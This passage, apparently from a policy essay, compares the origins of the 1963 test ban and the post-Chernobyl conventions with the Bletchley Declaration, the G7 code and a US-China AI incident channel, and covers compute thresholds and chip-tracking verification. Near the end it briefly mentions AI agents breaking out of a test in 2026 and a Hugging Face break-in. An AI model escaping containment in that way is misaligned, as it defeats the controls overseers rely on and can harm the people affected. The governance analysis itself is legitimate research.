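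The convention closely resembles these guidelines. The experts of 1984 thought that countries should report an actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and the drafters of 1986 used almost the same test. Both documents list similar information to send, allow a country to provide it in confidence, and call for contact points available at all hours. The Los Angeles Times reported that the guidelines were the basis for the convention.

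The negotiators of 1986 mainly changed who had to act and how firmly they were bound. The guidelines were suggestions for neighbouring countries that wanted to make their own arrangements. The convention creates a duty towards any party that an accident may affect, at any distance. The change mattered because the Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines but had still been slow to disclose the Chernobyl accident. When a reporter asked Blix what difference the convention would have made, he replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

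### Whether shocks finish agreements or start them

The Chernobyl case supports the claim that shocks finish agreements more often than they start them. Here, a shock counts as finishing an agreement if governments had already proposed or drafted its main content, and as starting one if they had not. By this standard, the missile crisis helped to finish the test ban and the hotline agreement, and Chernobyl finished the two conventions of 1986. Before ChatGPT's release, the Council of Europe was already negotiating its convention and the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration count as started by the shock, because governments began both after the release. The US-China incident channel is hard to classify, because the two governments had held one round of talks on AI risks but had not publicly proposed a channel before the spring of 2026.

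The total supports the claim, but the difference between binding and non-binding texts is more informative. All the binding agreements between states here grew out of proposals or negotiations that began before the shock. The two international texts that governments clearly started after a shock, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration, are both non-binding. The sample is small, though, and less varied than the number of agreements suggests, because the missile crisis accounts for two of the binding agreements and Chernobyl for another two.

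Later nuclear agreements were slow despite earlier preparation. Technical experts had been writing safety standards for nuclear power plants long before Chernobyl, but governments had regarded power plant safety as a national matter, and they adopted a binding convention on nuclear safety only in 1994, eight years after the accident. Compensation took even longer to settle. Governments already had treaties on liability for nuclear accidents, but they spent from 1988 to 2004 revising these and drafting new ones. Safety and compensation involved national control of reactors and who would pay for the damage, while the notification convention mostly required countries to share information.

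Fast agreements may have another explanation. Governments may find it easiest to prepare a text on subjects where they already nearly agree. Both the early draft and the quick agreement could then result from a proposal that asks for little, and having a draft ready would explain less of the speed. The test ban is a partial exception, because Khrushchev at first rejected the Western draft.

The claim also understates the effect of earlier shocks. Three Mile Island led to the guidelines from which negotiators wrote the notification convention seven years later. The Bikini test of 1954 prompted Nehru's call for a halt to testing, nine years before the test ban. Neither event had produced a binding agreement a year later. The effect of such shocks is easy to miss because they can start work on an agreement that is completed only after a later event.

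### Start dates and forgotten failures

Changing the start date can reverse the first result. Britain's policy changed after the public warnings of spring 2023, so one could count from those instead of from ChatGPT's release. The Bletchley Declaration came 224 days after the date of the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and 155 days after the statement on extinction, which is faster than the test ban by either count. But the treaty is faster still if counted from 2 July 1963, when Khrushchev publicly accepted a partial ban, because the three powers signed it 34 days later.

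The second count depends just as much on the start date. If work on the G7 code began with the OECD's 2019 principles, it took more than four years, nearly as long as the test ban took after the Geneva talks opened. That start date is hard to defend, because the principles are much more general than the code, but the example shows why it is better to compare texts than dates. The Western draft of August 1962 and the IAEA's guidelines contained most of what governments later agreed. No international text from before ChatGPT's release contained most of the G7 code or the Bletchley Declaration.

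The other objection is that people remember successes better than failures, so these cases cannot show how often a shock leads governments to complete an agreement. Some shocks make agreement harder. The First World War stopped negotiations over the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard for six years, as Levy and colleagues recount, and the rules that governments finally adopted in 1920 were radically different from the pre-war proposals. A shock can also help to end an existing agreement, and Young's *The politics of international regime formation* gives the example of a treaty on northern fur seals. The US refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending the treaty because animal rights advocates thought the treaty was inadequate, and many people believed that a sharp fall in the seal population was behind the refusal.

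The cases also do not prove that a binding agreement always needs an earlier draft. Levy and colleagues advise against looking for conditions that every successful negotiation must meet, because states can agree on shared rules in several ways.

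## Why the test ban was binding and the 2023 declarations were not

A ready draft helps explain why the nuclear negotiators finished quickly, but not why their text was binding, since governments can turn an old draft into a declaration just as easily. Four other differences might explain why only the test ban was binding. It restricted an activity that other countries could detect. Only three governments had to agree, and they carried out the tests themselves. Nuclear war frightened all of them, whereas ChatGPT displayed an ability that governments also wanted. Finally, the governments of 1963 were trying to write a treaty, and those of 2023 may not have been.

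### Turning a Bletchley sentence into a duty

Article I of the *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) requires each party to prohibit, prevent and not carry out nuclear explosions in the environments listed. A promise only not to carry out tests would restrain just a government's own laboratories. By also promising to prohibit and prevent them, each government accepted responsibility for nuclear explosions set off by anyone else at a place under its "jurisdiction or control".

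The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to a rule in its sentence on developers' responsibility for safety and testing. A drafter could turn that sentence into a duty by borrowing the test ban treaty's wording, so that each party would undertake "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the release of any frontier AI model that had not passed a safety test.

That would make states responsible for controlling their companies. But nobody could apply the rule, because the declaration has no usable definition of a frontier model. The UK government's text ties the term to "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, the rule would soon cover a large share of new models, including cheap ones. If "today" means whenever the rule is applied, a model could stop being covered a year after its release without having become any safer.

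The governments at Bletchley also did not name a safety test, set a pass mark or say who would see the results. They put "appropriate evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing" on their agenda for future work, so they knew these did not yet exist in a form they could agree on.

The test ban was easier to draft. It needed no numerical threshold because it bans every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, however small. It bans underground explosions only if they spread radioactive debris across a border. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 later capped underground tests at 150 kilotons.

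The preamble of the test ban treaty states aims without making them legal duties, as the whole Bletchley Declaration does. In it, the three governments say that they seek to end all nuclear tests "for all time" and are "determined to continue negotiations to this end". They could not agree on how to check a ban on underground tests, so they kept the complete ban as an aim and legally bound themselves only to the part that each could check from a distance.

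### What later research supplies

A compute threshold for AI already existed when the delegates met at Bletchley Park. Two days earlier, President Biden had required reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

Computing power is a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a "safety case", an argument showing that a system is safe. The paper uses computing thresholds instead because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to discuss the ideal version.

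The most complete draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supplies everything the Bletchley sentence lacks.

| | Test ban treaty, 1963 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Draft by Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
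|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Each state, for every place it controls | Nobody has a legal duty | Each state, for itself and everyone in its jurisdiction |
| What the duty is | To prohibit, prevent and not carry out nuclear explosions | Governments resolve to cooperate and to act "as appropriate" | Not to train models above a limit or permit others to |
| Threshold | Any explosion in three environments; underground, debris that crosses a border | None | 10<sup>24</sup> operations for new models, 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of existing ones |
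| How others check | With their own instruments | No provision | By tracking chips, inspecting sites and gathering intelligence |

Under this draft, anyone planning a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would have to submit the code and data in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips could operate only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

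The limits are severe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their draft shows that an AI duty can be as specific as Article I, but getting governments to accept one is much harder than writing it.

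Other proposals use very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify a level above which training would be illegal. Those levels run from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousandfold range.

The compute threshold determines what inspectors have to find. An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would need almost eight months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but less than two and a half days to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A hundred of them could reach 10<sup>24</sup> in almost eight months.

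According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it needs large cooling equipment that would look odd on an ordinary building of its size. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> would therefore mostly concern sites that satellites can see, but someone could break a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> inside a container.

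These estimates assume nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the builders tried to conceal them. Their detection figure also comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be better at finding such sites.

Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce these checks in about a year and later use them to monitor an international agreement.

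Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to find out. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence) and could offer some assurance fairly soon. The other three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around these until engineers make substantial progress on them.

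For now, governments depend on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the jurisdictions it examined, including the United States and the EU, had an independent technical way to confirm the figures companies report or to detect undeclared training runs.

A threshold on computing power could be well verified and still miss some of the most advanced models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds failed to capture "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps the thresholds but proposes that a panel of experts revise them regularly, since better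 methods let developers do more with less computing power.

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, nuclear inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that no comparable measurement reveals beforehand whether an AI system will cause harm.

### How far the thing restricted explains the difference

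If what an agreement restricts determines whether it is binding, governments would accept legal duties for activities they can define and check, and settle for declarations on the rest. The best support for this is the test ban itself. In the summer of 1963, three governments agreed to ban tests in three environments but failed to agree on underground tests, the only ones that required inspections. The governments, their weapons and their fears were the same in both cases, so this comparison holds more constant than any between 1963 and 2023.

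Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that governments had discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement, for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. Russia and Türkiye insisted on a definition before any discussion of rules, while most other states were content with a working description. A government that does not want rules can also use the lack of a definition as a reason to wait.

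The convention that followed Chernobyl counts against this explanation. It is binding, even though it has no inspections and lets the country where an accident happens judge whether the radioactive release could be significant abroad. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is also binding, and it has no computing threshold. Governments at Bletchley could have written a binding duty to warn each other about dangerous test results without first solving the problem of verification.

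The difficulty of defining and checking dangerous AI is therefore a good reason for not limiting AI development in 2023, but a poor one for not creating any legal duty at all. No public evidence shows that verification came up as an obstacle at Bletchley, whereas the nuclear powers had argued about inspections for years.

### How far the parties explain it

The number of governments involved is a poor guide to whether an agreement will be binding. The two main cases fit the pattern of small groups producing treaties and large ones producing declarations, with three governments in Moscow and 28 plus the European Union at Bletchley Park. Hardly any of the other cases do. The 94 delegations that met after Chernobyl adopted a binding convention, while the seven G7 allies produced a voluntary code. In 2026 the United States and China needed only each other's consent, but they published a promise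 rather than a treaty.

Who took part in 2023 seems to have affected how much the governments asked for, but not whether they made it law. The text agreed at Bletchley with China present demanded less than the G7's. The Bletchley testing statement, made without China, was more specific but no more binding. China's absence from the G7 could still matter more than the size of the group, because a G7 government might refuse to accept legal limits on its companies while Chinese companies remained free. But in 1963 three nuclear powers accepted a binding test ban even though France and China stayed outside it.

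Governments can make treaties covering privately owned AI, because they can promise to control what happens on their territory, as they did in Article I of the test ban treaty. The EU also agreed on legal duties for private developers a month after the Bletchley summit. But a government has to be able to keep its promise, and private ownership made that harder for the United States. Kennedy could halt atmospheric tests by giving orders to his own officials. Biden's order of October 2023 let officials demand information from AI companies, but it did not let them stop a training run. A treaty limiting such runs would first have needed a new American law or a bold reading of an old one.

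In June 2026, Asia Society found that the United States still had no agency that clearly decides whether a model is safe to release. That month's executive order encourages but does not require developers to let the government test certain models for up to 30 days before release. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate models either. Asia Society regards AI as the first technology of such importance that governments neither developed nor nurtured. Private ownership probably made a quick treaty harder in 2023, because the two leading powers had few institutions that could carry one out.

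### Fear of disaster and fear of falling behind

ChatGPT made it easier to imagine both an AI disaster and a rival country with better AI. Visible progress therefore strengthens the fear of disaster, which encourages restraint, along with the fear of falling behind, which encourages speed.

Public dislike can hold a technology back, as it has with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. But political leaders are unlikely to stop AI merely because voters are afraid if they believe that it will make the economy much larger and that a hostile country with superior AI could disarm their military. They will pay most attention to the experts they trust. In 2023 many of those experts signed the statement on extinction, which, unlike the pause letter, was compatible with continued development.

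On this account, governments will compete while paying for research that could help them decide whether to act later. This fairly describes 2023. Britain and the United States both acted to protect their position in AI, and the Bletchley summit mainly produced testing institutes and a scientific report, which provide information without restricting anyone. Baker and colleagues observe that American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have retreated from more ambitious rules to avoid falling behind each other. They cite a Chinese discussion in which failing to develop was called "the greatest threat to security".

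Governments wanted nuclear weapons too, and the superpowers went on building them and testing them underground after the treaty. So governments can want a technology and still accept a binding agreement about part of it.

The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether AI has an equivalent of atmospheric testing, something that harms everyone and that governments could give up while keeping most of what they want. Large training runs are a bad candidate. Scher and colleagues attribute recent advances mainly to increases in computing power, so a cap on training runs would remove what governments are competing for. Governments could replace atmospheric tests with underground ones, but no equally good substitute for a large training run is known.

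Keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons is a better candidate for a treaty, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. The two governments agreed on this in 2024, but only in a political statement. If competition were the only obstacle to a treaty, this one should have been easy to reach.

The accident cases are also mixed. Nobody wanted another Chernobyl, or wanted AI agents to break out of a test as they did in 2026. Governments quickly accepted a legal duty to report accidents like Chernobyl, but after the AI breakout the United States and China have so far only promised a channel. However, the breakout did much less harm, and the promise is only ten weeks old.

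Researchers disagree about whether a worse shock would change this. Baker and colleagues think that a near miss or an AI-enabled terrorist attack could create a consensus about the danger. They cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led to relatively quick cooperation, even between rivals. Asia Society, writing a month before the Hugging Face break-in, expected no "Trinity Moment" (named after the first nuclear explosion, in 1945) that would focus both governments on the danger. Events since then have been closer to what Asia Society expected.

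### Whether governments wanted a binding agreement

Governments often prefer to do without a treaty, whereas the explanations so far assume that something prevented one. Charles Lipson, in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. States use them to move quickly and quietly, to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and to remain free to change or abandon them. A treaty makes a promise more credible because each government publicly stakes its country's reputation on keeping it, which is also why a government that is unsure it can comply has reason to avoid one.

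Informal agreements can cover serious matters, and Lipson points out that the missile crisis ended with one. In the 1980s the United States said it would not undercut SALT II, an unratified treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, as long as the Soviet Union also complied. President Reagan criticised the treaty throughout and accused the Soviet Union of violating it, but the informal arrangement let him observe its limits without asking the Senate to approve them.

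Vague agreements can hide disagreement. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a list of principles for relations between the superpowers. Lipson describes the text as ambiguous and says it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted Soviet views on how the two sides might compete in other regions. The Bletchley Declaration carries a similar risk, since China and the United States could both endorse "safe" and "human-centric" AI while meaning different things by those terms.

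Scholars of international law use the broader term "soft law" for agreements that are imprecise, weakly binding or without an independent body to interpret them. Such agreements suit subjects that governments do not yet understand, because they let governments learn before committing themselves. They also leave national authorities more control and make it easier for governments with different aims to compromise. All these advantages applied in 2023. AI was changing within months, the US Senate could have blocked a treaty, and the EU and the United States disagreed about regulation.

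If the 2023 declarations were non-binding by choice, the record should show governments aiming for a declaration from the start, and Britain's does. The objectives published two months before the summit did not include a treaty, and the UK government's summary gives the summit's purpose as "to identify next steps". McCarron's *Bletchley Declaration signed at UK AI Safety Summit* quotes the government's announcement after the event that the declaration "fulfils key summit objectives". The objectives set in advance are better evidence, because governments tend to declare success whatever happens.

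The evidence on the other two powers is less direct. Soon after the summit, Branka Marijan of the disarmament organisation Project Ploughshares judged in the defence publication C4ISRNET that China would agree only to non-binding texts on its own terms, and that neither the United States nor its allies were very interested in "hard laws" on military AI. During the summit, Vice President Harris announced that 31 countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI, which was also voluntary. China was not among them. It had supported a different call for responsible military AI earlier in 2023, but Palayer and Bruun record that it declined to endorse the follow-up text, which 63 countries adopted in 2024. That text was also non-binding, so even an informal agreement could be more than China wanted.

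Marijan favours binding rules, and she was writing about military AI, which the Bletchley Declaration leaves out. More importantly, historians of 1963 can read the leaders' letters and their envoys' telegrams, but no such record is open yet for 2023. A government may have privately suggested a binding commitment and dropped it when another objected, though nothing published so far points to that.

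This explanation fits the nuclear cases less well. In 1963 Kennedy also needed Senate approval for a treaty and could have settled for a joint statement. But the three powers' informal pause in testing had collapsed, which gave them a reason to want a stronger promise. After Chernobyl, governments similarly replaced voluntary guidelines with a convention once the guidelines had failed. In 2023 no international arrangement on frontier AI had existed long enough to fail.

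The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were negotiating the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI when they endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so governments did not object to every binding text on the subject. The treaty's exemptions for defence and most research made it easier to accept.

Saying that governments issued a declaration because they preferred one explains little without the reason for their preference. Some of the likely reasons are the same as the other explanations: governments did not know what to restrict, had little control over developers, and feared falling behind.

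### What the cases can and cannot separate

The comparison is easier to see with the cases side by side.

| Subject | Could others check compliance? | Governments involved | Would it have limited something they wanted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, 1963 | Yes, from a distance | 3 | Partly, since they could test underground | Binding and in force |
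| Underground tests, 1963 | Only with disputed inspections | 3 | Yes | No agreement |
| Notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | Partly, once fallout had spread | 94 delegations | Hardly | Binding and in force |
| G7 code, 2023 | Only some actions | 7 and the EU | Hardly | Voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | It contains little to check | 28 and the EU | No | Non-binding |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Partly | 46 members, the EU and others | Hardly, given the exemptions | Binding in form, not in force |
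| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Not yet defined | 2 | Hardly | Promise |

The number of governments does not correlate with the results, so it cannot be the main cause. The two rows for 1963 have the same parties and differ only in the environment of the tests, so the choice of parties cannot explain their different results. Verification could, but its effect cannot be fully separated from what governments wanted, because the underground tests that were harder to verify were also the ones the American military most wanted to keep.

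Competition can explain why the commitments in the 2023 declarations are so modest, but it explains less well why they are not binding. A binding duty to attend a yearly meeting on AI safety would not have slowed any country's AI development. Governments might still have feared that a weak treaty would lead to a stronger one, as the UN climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, but there is no public evidence that anyone raised this at Bletchley.

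Governments' choice better explains why the 2023 declarations were not binding. This explanation fits Britain's published aims. It also fits the incident channel, since the agreement reached after Chernobyl shows that such a channel can be binding without inspections. But choice alone does not explain why the most powerful governments wanted so little from one another in 2023.

In 2023 a limit on frontier AI would have been hard to define and harder to check. It would have applied to companies that governments barely supervised, and to a technology that they were competing to build. Comparing the cases cannot show which of these obstacles mattered most, because all of them were present together and no case lacks only one of them.

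The incident channel could provide a cleaner test. If Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as an AI incident but still keep the arrangement informal, a missing definition will no longer be a good explanation for why they have no treaty on AI incidents.
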